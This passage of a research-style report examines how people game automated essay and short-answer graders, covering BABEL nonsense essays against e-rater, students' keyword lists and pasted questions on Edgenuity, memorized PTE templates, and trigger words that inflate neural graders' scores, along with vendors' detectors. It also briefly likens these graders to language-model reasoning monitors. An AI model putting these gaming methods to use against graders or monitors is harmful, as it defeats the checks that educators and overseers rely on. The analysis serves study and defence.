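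With one engine, the best combination raised the average score by more than a point on four of the ten prompts. Short-answer scales usually span only a few points, so this is a large gain for adding words at random. Adding two extra copies of the answer raised scores by 0.18 points on average with the same engine and by less with the other two. All three engines gave some credit for random words from the prompt.

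Cahill and colleagues conclude from Higgins and Heilman's results that susceptibility to gaming varies greatly between engines and that nobody can estimate it from an engine's design alone. The second point matters more to a buyer, who may know which features an engine uses and still not know how easily a student could exploit them.

The measure covers only the tricks on the list. An engine could resist copying, prompt words and academic vocabulary and still give a BABEL essay a 5. The largest Γ is therefore a lower bound on what a determined writer could gain. The patent partly addresses this by proposing search methods for cases with too many combinations to try. Genetic algorithms, for example, keep the variants that score best and modify them further. Such a search puts the engine under more optimization pressure, meaning that it selects more strongly for whatever the engine rewards.

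### Why nonsense adds up to a good score

Perelman compares an essay grader to a visitor who judges people by their bookshelves. Someone whose books cover three walls is probably well read, but an interior decorator can buy books by the foot to fill the same walls.

The weighted sum makes the problem worse, because it lets a surplus in one feature make up for a lack of another. Take an invented engine with two features, each measured in standard deviations above or below the average essay:

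score = 3.5 + 0.6 × organization + 0.6 × vocabulary

A good, honest essay that scores +1 on both organization and vocabulary gets 4.7, while a page of nonsense with average organization and a vocabulary score of +4 gets 5.9. If no essay in the training data scored anywhere near +4, the data contain no evidence of what such an essay deserves, and the formula is only extending the straight line that fitted the ordinary essays.

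BABEL's vocabulary is far outside the normal range. Cahill and colleagues compared its essays with good-faith essays that had received similar e-rater scores, using a statistic that is 0 when two groups have the same spread of values on a feature and 1 when they don't overlap at all. It was 1.00 for vocabulary sophistication on all five tasks and at least .97 for average word length. For mechanics it was only .21 to .37, so the nonsense looked fairly normal on that feature. An ordinary reader would notice at once that nobody writes with words this rare, but the researchers explain that e-rater uses only the value of each feature and doesn't check whether that value is usual. BABEL's essays scored high because they combined varied sentences, transition words and sophisticated vocabulary with few detectable errors.

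BABEL's grammar is not perfect, but errors that the software fails to detect do not lower the score. The essay about theatre contains "a affirmation" and the verb "enlightenmented". Perelman cites studies in which the classroom version of e-rater found only about 40% of article errors and about 25% of preposition errors.

A human grader would not add things up this way, and would give an essay that made no sense a low grade however good its spelling, transitions or vocabulary. A weighted sum has no requirement that an essay make sense, which is why vendors put such requirements in separate advisories. According to Perelman, ETS's advisories flagged problems such as excessive repetition, text copied from the prompt, off-topic essays and unusual length. BABEL's essays passed all of these checks because they used keywords from the prompt, were of normal length and didn't repeat themselves enough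 to be caught.

### What the attackers knew and how hard they tried

Knowing how the engine worked helped, and that knowledge was not hard to get. The writers in 2001 had a briefing from ETS, and the BABEL team had a journal article that anyone could read. The schoolboy in Virginia apparently had neither. Cruder weaknesses take less knowledge to exploit, but they are also the easiest for vendors to fix. Knowledge was not always enough, either. Bejar and colleagues worked at the company that made e-rater, but their substitutions gained little because they changed so few words.

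The BABEL team had a considerable advantage over the experts of 2001 in finding out what a grader rewards. The experts had to compose each trick essay by hand and guess how e-rater would respond. The BABEL team did four weeks of work once, and after that each new essay took almost no effort. They could also submit an essay to the practice site, look at the score and try again.

A test taker has neither the generator nor the running feedback. Perelman and the ETS researchers agree that no student could produce BABEL's text in an exam, but they disagree about whether this matters. Cahill and colleagues call BABEL an extreme example and suspect that an essay with a little nonsense among reasonable sentences would be harder to detect. Perelman never expected students to use the program, but he argued that they could learn to imitate it by memorizing rare words and padding sentences with redundant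 pairs such as "undoubtedly and indubitably".

Length is probably the hardest part to imitate. The GRE allowed 30 minutes for each essay, so writing 950 words required typing about 32 words a minute without pausing. Many people can type that fast if they already know what to write.

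## Did scores lose their meaning when real students gamed them?

Nobody's admission or course grade depended on the BABEL essays or the trick essays of 2001. Evidence about real students is patchier because people who fool a grader to get a better mark don't usually announce it. But at the start of the 2020 school year, Dana Simmons, a history professor at the University of California, described on Twitter how her 12-year-old son was doing it to get perfect marks from Edgenuity, an online learning platform. More than 20,000 American schools used Edgenuity.

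### Keywords on Edgenuity

Edgenuity's grader was much cruder than e-rater. It marked short answers, usually a few sentences long, by looking for keywords. The Independent's *Students uncover method to manipulate AI grading algorithm* quotes the rule from the company's website. For some questions, an answer with no keywords got 0% and an answer with at least one got 100%. For others, the mark depended on how many keywords the answer contained.

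Simmons's son, Lazare, got 50% on his first history assignment. According to Fox Business' *Students outwit remote-learning algorithm to boost grades*, the mark appeared less than a second after he submitted his answers, so his mother realized that no teacher had read them. The platform also showed the correct answers after each assignment, and she guessed from these that the software was searching for keywords. After that, Lazare wrote two proper sentences and added a list of words that seemed relevant.

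Under the one-keyword rule, such a list succeeds if it contains a single keyword, and wrong words carry no penalty. If each word had, say, a one in five chance of being a keyword, a list of seven would succeed with probability 1 − 0.8⁷, or about 79%.

Curmudgucation's *A Seventh Grader Kicks Edgenuity's Dumb Robograding Butt* (2020) includes one of Lazare's winning answers, to a question about how Constantinople's location made it rich. The answer ends with "Profit Diversity Spain Gaul China India Africa", but the two sentences before that list are a decent answer, explaining that the city lay between two seas and on many trade routes. They may well have contained a keyword already. This example therefore doesn't support Simmons's claim that Lazare got an A+ "without learning a thing."

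Other students' methods cast more doubt on the platform's scores. Techdirt's *Students, Parents Figure Out School Is Using AI To Grade Exams* quotes a report from The Verge in which two high school students said they often pasted the question into the answer box. One had done this for a whole semester and got full credit "pretty much every time," even though a pasted question shows no knowledge. A third student submitted batches of related words only when "completely clueless," and this worked more often than not.

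These tricks were easy to discover because students saw their mark and the correct answers at once and could try something else on the next question. Some schools also allowed several attempts. Bridgeway Academy, for example, gives students three attempts at each quiz or test and counts the highest grade (*Edgenuity how many quiz attempts do I have*), so a failed trick does no harm. Retakes mostly repeated the same questions, according to a Slate report that Curmudgucation cites.

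Teachers could override the marks, and Edgenuity responded to criticism by saying its algorithms only gave "scoring guidance to teachers." But overrides seem to have been rare. One student told The Verge that if teachers were looking at the answers, "they didn't care."

Imagine Learning, which now sells Edgenuity, has since added several defences. *Plagiarism Checker, Speed Radar Features Added to Imagine Learning Edgenuity Platform* (Kuykendall, 2022) describes a plagiarism checker and a warning for teachers when a student moves through the material too fast. Imagine Learning's *Promote the Highest Standards of Academic Integrity* (2024) also lists a detector for AI-written text, a browser that blocks other programs, and settings that limit retakes or hide questions a student has already seen. These features are suited to other kinds of cheating. *Students Search for Shortcuts as Virtual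 Schooling Expands* (Palmer, 2020) describes one example, a program that a high school student wrote to skip Edgenuity's videos and fill in practice answers. Limiting retakes and hiding questions would slow trial and error, but none of the listed features would lower the mark for a word list.

It is unclear whether the company ever changed the keyword rule. Its descriptions of its integrity tools don't mention the rule, and in November 2022 a user on SmartCustomer's *How does it automatically grade the short answer questions* (2019) still complained of losing points on acceptable answers that lacked a certain keyword. One comment on a review site is weak evidence, but it does point to another problem with the rule: a student who gives the right answer in different words can get a zero. In 2024 the company announced that it had added an AI grading assistant for teachers to EdgeEX, which it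 described as the next generation of Edgenuity (Imagine Learning, 2024).

### The gap for mainland China

Gaming e-rater on the GRE brings no direct reward, because human raters determine the grade and e-rater's score only serves as a check. But each essay gets both a human and a machine score, so ETS researchers could see where the two differ. Wendler and Bridgeman report the following averages for issue essays written in 2009 and 2010. The last column is e-rater's average minus the human average, in standard deviations.

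| Test takers | Essays | Human average | E-rater average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | 4,005 | 2.96 | 3.41 | +0.68 |
| India | 7,887 | 2.99 | 3.06 | +0.09 |
| South Korea | 1,008 | 2.81 | 2.84 | +0.02 |
| Japan | 303 | 3.18 | 3.16 | −0.02 |
| Taiwan | 672 | 2.76 | 2.73 | −0.06 |
| African Americans | 6,263 | 3.53 | 3.46 | −0.09 |

The gap for mainland China had already been as large as 0.60 standard deviations in data from 2006 and 2007. ETS researchers thought the cause was probably cultural rather than linguistic, because Taiwan shares the mainland's language but had no such gap. They suggested that coaching schools on the mainland were encouraging students to memorize large chunks of generic, grammatically correct text. Human raters are trained to mark down off-topic text, but e-rater could not recognize it. The gap was smaller on the argument task, where a generic passage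 is harder to fit in, and the researchers took this as support for their explanation.

The dates complicate this story, because the essays from 2006 and 2007 predate ETS's use of e-rater on the GRE. Anyone who memorized passages for them was trying to impress human raters. A 1999 study by Jill Burstein and Martin Chodorow had already found that e-rater gave native speakers of Chinese higher scores than human raters did. If coaching caused the gap, the coaches were probably preparing students for human raters, at least at first, and the resulting essays happened to have the features that e-rater rewards.

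ETS's own follow-up, *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans* (Ramineni and Williamson, 2018), used the data from 2009 and 2010 and offered other explanations. Test takers in mainland China wrote longer issue essays than the whole population did, with higher scores for organization and vocabulary but more errors of grammar, usage and mechanics. Expert raters then regraded 90 issue essays from mainland China whose human and machine scores were especially far apart. The researchers concluded that e-rater seemed too lenient on language errors, gave too much credit for length and sometimes too little for content.

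They also noticed that human raters seemed to follow conditional rules. For example, a rater might give an essay no more than a 3 if its errors often obscure the meaning, but e-rater's weighted sum has no such limit.

A student who wrote a long, ambitious essay full of mistakes without any coaching would get the same advantage from e-rater. But memorized passages would also make essays longer, better organized and richer in rare words, so both explanations could account for these features. The errors fit coaching less well, since memorized text is supposed to be grammatically correct, although a student could surround a correct passage with faulty sentences of their own.

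The raters did find a lot of "shell text", stock phrases that would fit an essay on almost any topic, in the essays from China, according to a passage of the 2018 report quoted in TOEFL Resources' *TOEFL Gangnam Style Part Four*. But the raters were reading essays with unusually large gaps, so we can't tell from their impression how common shell text was in ordinary essays from the mainland, or whether it was rarer in Taiwan.

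In another ETS study, *Length of Textual Response as a Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategy*, Bejar, VanWinkle and colleagues (2013) tested whether such phrases affected scores. They used a program to detect shell language in more than 200,000 GRE essays and had a selection of the essays regraded. They found no evidence that shell language had affected the official scores, but those scores come from human raters, so the result is only weak evidence about e-rater. The official scores were also more lenient than the new ones, so the human grades in these comparisons are not a fixed standard.

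So ETS did not prove that coaching caused the gap, and Ramineni and Williamson presented their explanations only as hypotheses. Comparing coached with uncoached students, or rescoring the essays without the memorized passages, would give better evidence. South Korea also has a large test-coaching industry, yet its gap was only 0.02, so coaching in general can't be the explanation, though a particular kind of coaching might be.

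### Lower machine scores for African Americans

On argument essays from 2006 and 2007, e-rater scored African American test takers up to 0.18 standard deviations lower than human raters did. In a sample that ETS analyzed by gender and ethnicity, their average score was about 3.1 from e-rater and 3.3 from human raters. This gap is much smaller than the one for mainland China and in the opposite direction, and there is no reason to think gaming caused it.

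A group's scores can differ in this way simply because its essays have a different mix of strengths from the essays used to set e-rater's weights. If some writers are better at criticizing an argument than at the features e-rater counts, human raters may reward the criticism while e-rater largely misses it. ETS did not establish that this happened. A newer grader, the language model GPT-4o, also differed from human raters when ETS had it grade 13,121 student essays, according to The Hechinger Report. It scored the essays almost a point lower than humans did on average, and marked Asian Americans down by a further quarter point.

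The China gap shows that the proxies and the human judgments diverged for one group. That can happen when people write in good faith, so the gap can't by itself show that anyone gamed e-rater. The gap for African Americans is in one respect more worrying, because if e-rater's score had counted, these writers would have lost points without trying to exploit anything.

### Templates in the Pearson Test of English

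Better evidence of memorization comes from the Pearson Test of English (PTE), whose results can affect access to jobs, universities and residency. Memorizing a whole essay is not much use when the test draws on a large pool of questions, so test takers memorize essay templates with blanks for the topic.

*Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (Samant, Becker and colleagues, 2025) includes a template from the internet with more than 200 words and only four blanks. It opens with "a colossal upsurge in the number of people believing that", followed by the first blank. The rest praises the topic's benefits in terms that would suit almost any topic. Like many good essays, it has advanced vocabulary, linking phrases, varied sentences and few errors. The BABEL and synonym experiments did not test this kind of text, which mostly makes sense and which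 a person can reproduce from memory.

The Pearson researchers built a detector that compares each response with known template fragments and the wording of the question, then measures how much of the text matches neither. In a test on 106 responses, it flagged 32 of the 55 that people had labelled as heavily templated, or 58%, and none of the other 51. With only 32 flags, though, the true share of mistaken flags could still be as high as about 9%.

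People have trouble recognizing templates too. Separately, Pearson had 4,000 responses read twice, and the two readings agreed on whether a response used a template only 77% of the time (kappa = .45). Raters often give the writer the benefit of the doubt when they first see a template, and become suspicious only after reading nearly the same words several times. The first reading found templates in 71% of the responses, but Samant and colleagues don't explain how the responses were selected, so this figure doesn't estimate how many PTE takers use templates.

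After Pearson started using the detector, the share of responses it flagged fell steadily. The team looked at recent responses and social media and found that test takers had switched to new templates rather than giving them up, and that influencers and forum users were discussing how the "algorithm had changed." After each update to the detector, the share of flagged responses jumped, then declined again.

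That is strong evidence that many people were trying to game the test and adapted quickly, but much weaker evidence about how much this inflated their scores. Pearson withheld the percentages and dates, and Samant and colleagues don't report how many points a template gained before or after the detector, so the scores of people who used templates may have been far too high or only slightly too high.

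### How far the damage went

Edgenuity's marks lost their meaning on questions where pasting in the question earned 100%, at least for students who did this. Nobody has counted those students, and the evidence comes from a handful who spoke to reporters. Privacy International's *Students and parents learn to game Edgenuity algorithmic grading system* notes that short answers were only a small part of the assigned work, so course grades may have kept most of their meaning.

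On the GRE, the damage was limited to some groups of test takers. Essays from mainland China made up about 4% of the roughly 101,000 issue essays in the 2009–10 sample, so their excess of 0.45 points over the human scores raised e-rater's overall average by only about 0.02 points. E-rater passed all its checks for the whole population, and its scores stayed close to the human ones for most countries. But anyone using its scores to compare applicants from mainland China and Taiwan would have seen an average difference of 0.68 points, more than three times the 0.20 points that human raters found.

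Access to scores explains much of the contrast with Edgenuity. Lazare and his mother needed only a few days to find a winning method because they saw the result of every answer immediately. GRE takers never see the score that e-rater gives their exam essay, although some paid for its scores on the practice site. PTE takers have to wait for a result and can learn little from just one, but influencers and test-preparation companies can find a template that works by pooling the experience of many people, some of whom take the test several times.

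Whether people game a grader depends on the effort required as well as the stakes. In *Automated test grading has moved way past Scantron bubble sheets*, Scott (2020) asked Andreas Oranje, an ETS vice president, about students who gamed graders with keywords. Oranje replied that a system so easy to game "needs to be revisited," but that a tool for learning has different requirements from one used for big life decisions. That distinction is reasonable when considering the harm from a wrong score, but low stakes don't guarantee that people will leave a grader alone. Seventh-grade history homework has low stakes, but adding seven words to an answer takes almost no effort. Few people would memorize 200 words of padding for homework, while a PTE taker who needs a visa may think it worthwhile. High stakes also give the testing company more reason to keep looking for templates.

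Test-preparation advice has begun to change in response. TOEFL Resources' *My Final Word on Templated Responses* warns that a template which does more than organize an answer probably breaks the TOEFL's rules, and that ETS uses software to check for passages that resemble other people's. Samant and colleagues report that online videos about the PTE increasingly tell viewers that a template alone won't earn a high score. The videos advise them to write about the actual question, fill the template's blanks with more than single words and avoid mistakes in what they add. Someone who follows this advice may still memorize half the essay, but needs enough English to write the rest.

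## What did the vendors' fixes stop, and what did they miss?

When someone found a way to fool an essay grader, the vendor usually left the scoring formula alone and added an advisory. This protects honest writers, whose scores stay the same unless the advisory flags them by mistake. But a gamed essay that gets past the advisories keeps its full undeserved score, because the formula still rewards the same things.

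### Advisories for crude tricks

MY Access' *Types of Flagged Essays in the Portfolio with Samples and Solutions* (2026) lists the current rules of a classroom product that uses IntelliMetric. The product gives no score to an essay with fewer than 50 words or fewer than three punctuated sentences. It also flags essays that have too few keywords related to the prompt, repeat passages, copy text from the prompt, contain serious syntax errors, or use too many uncommon or misspelled words.

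Such rules can stop the crudest tricks, such as pasting in the same paragraph several times, which worked well on e-rater in 2001. But students can often satisfy them without writing better. The sample for the repetition flag is a student's paragraph that repeatedly complains that homework is bad because it causes stress. The advice is to find words or phrases that occur more than three times in a paragraph and use synonyms or rephrase them. A student who did this could clear the flag and still make the same point just as many times.

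A flag also doesn't prove that a pupil cheated. In other MY Access samples, one pupil left out the spaces after full stops and another pasted an essay under the wrong prompt.

*Atypical Inputs in Educational Applications* (Yoon, Cahill and colleagues, 2018) describes how e-rater's filters work on a high-stakes English test. A human reads each essay first and sets aside gibberish and off-topic answers. Software then looks for strange sequences of parts of speech, a sign that the text isn't English, and compares the essay's length and vocabulary with those of the engine's training essays. It also flags an essay if part of the engine, such as the program that analyses sentence structure, signals that its output may be unreliable. The rates below come from more than two million essays, with final scores from 0 to 5.

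| Reason for the flag | Share of essays | Average final score |
|---|---|---|
| Human reader found the essay unscorable | 0.47% | 0.04 |
| Software detected non-English text | 0.02% | 0.96 |
| Essay too unlike the training essays | 0.95% | 2.65 |
| Engine component unsure of its output | 0.06% | 1.09 |

The human readers removed the worst essays before the software saw them, so the table can't show how much gibberish the software would have caught on its own. The filter that flagged the most essays compares each one with the training set. ETS deliberately has it err on the side of flagging, and the average score of 2.65 suggests that many of the essays it flagged were ordinary.

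A bigger weakness is that a filter that looks for essays the engine can't process will miss an essay written to suit the engine. Yoon and colleagues point out that a gamed essay may change the feature values only subtly, inflating the score while every component appears to work.

*Evaluating the Advisory Flags and Machine Scoring Difficulty* (Zhang, Chen and Ruan, 2016) found that some of e-rater's flags were more consistent than others at detecting essays that machine and human would score differently. The length advisory was easy to avoid, since Perelman lists two BABEL essays that stayed just under the limit, at 998 words, and got a 6.

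ETS has continued to develop its advisories. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Systems and Methods for Treatment of Aberrant Responses*, patented a procedure that screens an essay both before and after scoring. Criterion, ETS's classroom service, sometimes shows students a score and an advisory message together, so a student who fools it may still see the inflated score with a warning. ETS says it is still working on detecting nonsense and off-topic responses.

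### The BABEL detector

None of the 2014 advisories stopped BABEL's essays, so Cahill and colleagues built a detector for them. They used a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each classify an essay through a series of tests, with the most common classification taken as the result. The tests used the same feature values that e-rater uses for scoring. To make the task reasonably hard, the researchers chose good-faith essays that answered the same prompts as BABEL's and had similar e-rater scores.

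They trained the random forest on 165,070 essays. It then correctly classified all of another 41,260 essays, 21,851 from BABEL and 19,409 from students.

The researchers then ran the detector on 434,656 essays from real tests. It flagged 90 of them, or about 0.02%, according to the counts in their table. Their abstract gives the number as 76, but that covers only one task, in which students of English summarize and compare two sources. Human raters had given 58 of the 90 essays a zero or no score, 31 a score of 1, and one a score of 2. The detector therefore did almost no harm to honest writers. This trial could not measure how many cheats it would catch, because nobody could run BABEL in a test centre.

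One of the flagged essays, a summary of a text about flatworms, refers to the "perusing" section and a lack of "characteristic predators". The writer apparently meant the reading section and natural predators. Cahill and colleagues remark only that the essay has many misspellings and some long, rare words, not always used correctly. It looks as if someone replaced ordinary words with synonyms. The detector may therefore help against tricks other than BABEL, though this is only one essay.

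The perfect test result was easy for a random forest to achieve. BABEL's vocabulary was so far outside the normal range that a single cut-off for word rarity would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. Two other features, one for grammaticality and one for the correct use of prepositions and common word combinations, came close to doing the same.

ETS could have made such a rule without any BABEL essays, by flagging every essay whose words were rarer than those of any honest essay in its files. *Improving performance of automated scoring through detection of outliers* (2013) had recommended something similar, because designers can't anticipate every kind of essay and people should judge the essays whose machine scores are uncertain. A check for unusual values only helps if it measures the right feature, but word rarity was an obvious candidate, since e-rater already measured and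 gave credit for it.

The test also provides little evidence that the detector would catch new tricks. The researchers pooled the essays and split them at random, so the nonsense in the test came from the same generator as the nonsense in training, and mostly or entirely from the same prompts. The result shows that the forest can recognize more BABEL essays. A fairer test of whether it can detect other nonsense would use a different generator, or a version of BABEL with a smaller vocabulary. Cahill and colleagues note that BABEL's question "Why is holiday so boisterous to gluttony?" makes no more sense with "rowdy" and "greed" in place of the rarer words. A generator that used the plainer words would remove the detector's best clue, although the odd word combinations might still be detectable.

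Gamed answers can be easier to spot on some questions than on others in the same test. *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems* (2025) simulated answers from people who didn't know the material, for example by drawing random words from a medical case description. The fake answers to one question were well separated from the correct ones and looked easy to identify, but on another question the two groups overlapped considerably.

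Cahill and colleagues wrote in a 2018 article that ETS was building their BABEL detector into e-rater as a new advisory. The advisory would send a flagged essay to another human, or score it zero where no human was available, as on a practice site. ETS received a patent on the detector in December 2023, with Cahill and colleagues listed as the inventors.

### A tool no student could use

In 2020 Perelman called the detector "a solution in search of a problem". Because no student could use BABEL during an exam, Perelman thought ETS had solved only a public relations problem. Perelman also thought the detector would almost certainly miss essays by students whom test-preparation companies had coached to write in a similar way.

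Cahill and colleagues also expected essays that were only partly nonsense to be harder to identify, and they call detecting nonsense more generally "the bigger research challenge".

The mixed essay is harder to detect. If e-rater does use the median word frequency, one nonsense sentence in five would barely change it, so the detector would lose its clearest signal. The writer would gain little on that feature, but the added sentences would still make the essay longer, which e-rater rewards. A student's best strategy might therefore be to add fluent padding in fairly ordinary words, which is also much easier to memorize than BABEL's vocabulary.

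Perelman's complaint is a little unfair, because critics had used BABEL as their main evidence for years and ETS could hardly have left e-rater open to it. The detector is also useful where no human reads the essay. But it does little to answer the charge that e-rater rewards coachable habits. Cahill and colleagues describe a common pattern in which someone finds a trick and developers then try to block it. They see this as a reason to keep looking for new tricks and to develop better features, while Perelman concludes that machines should not score high-stakes writing tests at all.

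Human readers can sometimes spot coaching that a formula would reward. Perelman cites a 1983 account of readers at Brooklyn College who found a batch of placement essays that all used "however", "accordingly" and "therefore" in the same order, paragraph by paragraph. The readers could not have told from any single essay that the writers had learned this from the same source. A detector that compares essays with each other, or with material from coaching companies, could in principle find such patterns too.

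### Detectors that go out of date

Pearson's template detector works along these lines, and its list of template fragments needs upkeep. Samant and colleagues decided against an ordinary text classifier because it would have learned to recognize only the templates in its training data. Staff can add fragments to the detector's list without retraining the model. The detector caught 71% of the heavily templated responses in the training set but a smaller share in the test set, and it missed some because their templates were not on the list.

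When test takers switched to new templates, Pearson added those it found online and developed a way to find others automatically. Each update worked for a while. Blocking templates can make the scores more accurate if people respond by writing more of the essay themselves, even though the scoring engine is no better at judging writing. The recent change in online advice suggests that some have begun to do so.

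ETS faces a similar race to detect essays written by language models. The aim is a little different, because an AI-written essay may deserve its score as writing and still reveal nothing about the person who submitted it. *AI-generated Essays* (2024) describes detectors that use e-rater's features, as the BABEL detector did, along with a measure of how predictable the text is to a language model.

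*Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (Hao, 2026) tested whether detectors trained on one model's essays work on another's. Hao, who works at ETS, generated 400 essays on two GRE prompts with each of several OpenAI models, up to GPT-5, and trained a separate detector for each model. The detectors did very well on essays from the model they were trained on, but Hao warns that methods that work today may get substantially worse as newer models appear.

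For tests with few, fixed prompts, ETS researchers also have GPTCollider, which checks a student's essay for text that overlaps with a large pool of perhaps 200 AI-written essays on the same prompt. Like Pearson's list, the pool covers only what someone thought to include. Hao adds that no generally applicable method can reliably identify essays that mix human and AI writing, so these can escape detection much as partly nonsensical essays can.

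A record of how the student typed the essay might help with both problems. People who compose as they write tend to pause, go back and revise, and Hao cites studies in which these patterns distinguished composition from copying. People typing out a memorized passage may also do this less, but that would need to be tested separately.

### Keeping researchers out

Vendors can also make it harder for outsiders to study their engines. When Perelman wanted to compare Criterion's grammar feedback with Microsoft Word's, ETS insisted on reviewing the findings before publication, according to the blog post *Why ETS Might Not Want to Let Les Perelman In* (2014). If Perelman rejected its corrections, he could publish only without naming ETS or its products. He offered to show ETS the results in advance and discuss them, but refused to give it control over the text. ETS did not deny setting these conditions,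 but denied that they were censorship.

The blogger had some sympathy for the vendors, arguing that Perelman had set out to trick the software with a program students would never use, and that few companies would help someone do that. The blogger recommended buying Criterion for a class and studying it under ordinary conditions, without telling ETS. Perelman replied that ETS's terms of use for classrooms already prohibited publishing research without its permission.

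These restrictions did not keep people from fooling e-rater. Perelman's team paid to use the practice site, and their results led to the BABEL detector. Pearson's refusal was more effective because it kept its engine out of the BABEL experiment, but it also meant that Pearson learned nothing from the experiment. A coaching company that finds a weakness has every reason to keep it quiet and sell it, whereas a critic will publish it and give the vendor a chance to respond.

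Secrecy about the scoring criteria is a harder trade-off. Perelman argues that ETS should tell all applicants what e-rater rewards, since those who can afford coaching will find out anyway. That would be fairer, but it would also help people game e-rater. BABEL relied on the description of e-rater that ETS researchers published in 2006.

### Changing what earns points

The fixes described so far leave the scoring formula unchanged, but the 2016 version of e-rater added three features to it. One estimates coherence from transition words and chains of related vocabulary, another measures how natural the word sequences are, and the third measures how well an essay uses source material. ETS made other updates too, so no one can tell how much any one feature contributed. The table combines Perelman's reading of ETS's charts with the gap in coherence that Cahill and colleagues measured between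 BABEL and good-faith essays. A gap of 1 again means no overlap.

| Task | BABEL's scores from the 2016 engine | Coherence gap |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate school, own position | Mostly 4s, the rest 3s | .59 |
| Graduate school, critique of an argument | Mostly 3s, the rest 4s | .22 |
| Teacher training | About 75% 5s, a little lower than before | .57 |
| English proficiency, opinion | Down from 5s to 4s | .41 |
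| English proficiency, two sources | Almost all 5s, unchanged | .88 |

Cahill and colleagues accept that the scores are still much higher than the essays deserve. Perelman calls the results for the two English tasks the most frightening, and they may be even worse than he thought. His critique assumes a scale from 1 to 6, but Yoon and colleagues describe an English test with a maximum score of 5. If that scale applies here, nearly every nonsense essay on the last task got full marks.

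The scores didn't change on the task with the largest coherence gap, possibly because the difference is in BABEL's favour. The gap measures the size of the difference between the two groups, not its direction, and BABEL uses many transition words and repeats its keywords, which this feature measures. Or the feature may have too little weight on this task to change the rounded score.

The researchers also tried a more direct measure of whether an essay's words belong together. They represented each word as a list of 300 numbers, learned from a large collection of news articles so that words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. They then defined an essay's cohesion as the average similarity between all pairs of its content words. On the English opinion task, cohesion was 0.132 for good-faith essays and 0.093 for BABEL's.

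If the values follow a bell curve, flagging essays below 0.100 on that task would catch about 99% of the BABEL essays and wrongly flag about 2% of the good-faith essays. That 2% is a hundred times the share of real essays that the BABEL detector flagged. On the task with two sources, good-faith essays averaged only 0.103, so the same cut-off would wrongly flag about 39% of them. Cahill and colleagues thought the measure was promising but needed further research.

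This kind of cohesion is a better proxy for meaning than word length, but it is still a proxy. The average ignores word order, so shuffling an essay's words would not change the average, and a bare list of related words like the one Lazare gave Edgenuity could score very well.

Cahill and colleagues expected the 2016 engine to score more accurately than its predecessor. Perelman asked for its correlation and kappa with human scores, and whether it still scored test takers from mainland China too high and African Americans too low. Those figures matter because a new feature can lower the scores of nonsense essays without making the scores of real essays more accurate. The advisories and the BABEL detector blocked particular tricks without changing what the engine measured. The 2016 features did change what earned points, but on their own they lowered the scores of nonsense essays by only about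 a point on some tasks and not at all on another.

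## Do neural and language-model graders resist gaming better?

BABEL's nonsense got past e-rater, which only adds up measurements. A grader that processes the whole text might be harder to fool. Reasoning monitors might be too, for the same reason, since most of them are language models.

Neural graders learn their own features from scored essays. Language-model graders are general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, that receive an essay and written grading instructions.

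### Scrambled essays

In *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems* (2020), Kabra, Bhatia and colleagues altered 2,600 pupils' answers from the Hewlett Foundation's 2012 competition and compared the scores before and after. Their programs changed up to a quarter of each text, for example by inserting song lyrics or false facts, cutting off the ending or shuffling the sentences. They tested four neural-network graders and an older feature-based engine called EASE.

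None of these changes improves an essay, so a good grader should lower the score. Most of the 200 people surveyed did this. When the programs had inserted song lyrics, 92% of the respondents gave the altered text a lower mark, and the average mark fell by about a third. EASE raised the scores of about 80% of the altered essays. A neural grader that compares each essay with stored examples of every grade raised about half of the scores and lowered the other half. Another neural grader, LSTM-MoT, lowered about 90% of the scores.

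Kabra and colleagues also had all five graders score BABEL essays on eight prompts. The table averages their results, where 0% is the lowest possible score and 100% is the highest.

| Grader | Type | Average score for BABEL essays |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-based grader | Neural, with added features | 92% |
| Memory network | Neural | 81% |
| EASE | Feature-based | 65% |
| LSTM-MoT | Neural | 45% |
| SkipFlow | Neural | 34% |

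The worst result is surprising because the BERT-based grader was designed to resist fake essays. Liu, Xu and Zhu (2019), in *Automated Essay Scoring based on Two-Stage Learning*, trained one network to give low scores to essays with shuffled sentences and another to give low scores to off-topic essays. A final formula combined their outputs with an overall neural score and features such as length and grammar errors. When the researchers added shuffled essays to the test, each with a correct score of zero, graders without the two extra networks reached a kappa of only .12 or .13. The full system reached .65 with shuffled essays and .88 with off-topic essays.

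But the test used the same two kinds of fake essay as the training. A BABEL essay has no original order to disturb, and it repeats keywords from the prompt, so it may well have passed both checks. ETS's BABEL detector had a similar limitation.

### A few words decide the score

Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive*, investigated why such failures occur. They studied SkipFlow, a memory network and a simple BERT-based grader of their own, whose kappas with human scores averaged between .74 and .78. They used a mathematical technique to divide each essay's score among its words according to how much each contributed, then deleted the words that contributed least.

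The BERT-based grader kept 95% of its agreement with human scores when a quarter of the words were removed from the essays, and the other two graders kept as much with even more words removed. Shuffling the sentences changed the scores by only 2 to 10%. Singla and colleagues call this insensitivity overstability. Two experienced human raters who read samples of the altered essays agreed that the shuffled ones deserved lower scores, and often commented that they couldn't understand them.

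The graders' scores depended on which words an essay contained but hardly on their order. Ellis Page's program had the same weakness in the 1960s. Neural networks can use word order, but training only rewards them for matching human scores, and in honest essays word choice presumably predicts those scores well enough without it.

The same reliance on a few words produced the opposite failure, oversensitivity. Singla and colleagues searched for short strings of words that would raise the score of any essay. Three words about loyalty and friendship raised SkipFlow's score for every answer to one question, by half the scale on average. Across the prompts and graders they reported, adding three words raised the scores of 41 to 100% of essays. The added words generally worked best on answers of about 150 words and worst on stories of about 650.

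Some of these trigger words were rare in the training essays and appeared almost only at one score level. If a word occurs in three essays and all three got top marks, a network can easily learn to treat it as a sign of quality. Finding the trigger words required access to the inside of the grader, which test takers don't have. But most of the words also worked on other prompts, so one person with access could share them with everyone else.

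Neural graders did not share all of e-rater's scoring patterns. In the three neural graders that Singla and colleagues studied, rare words such as "legerdemain" lowered the score and common words such as "celebration" raised it, contrary to the usual complaint that machines reward obscure vocabulary.

Repetition, an old trick against e-rater, still worked against a neural grader. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM-based AES*, Ravindran and Choi (2025) tested a grader based on DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, and found that duplicating text raised scores by an average of 0.93 points on a scale from 1 to 6.

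### Detectors and training on fake answers

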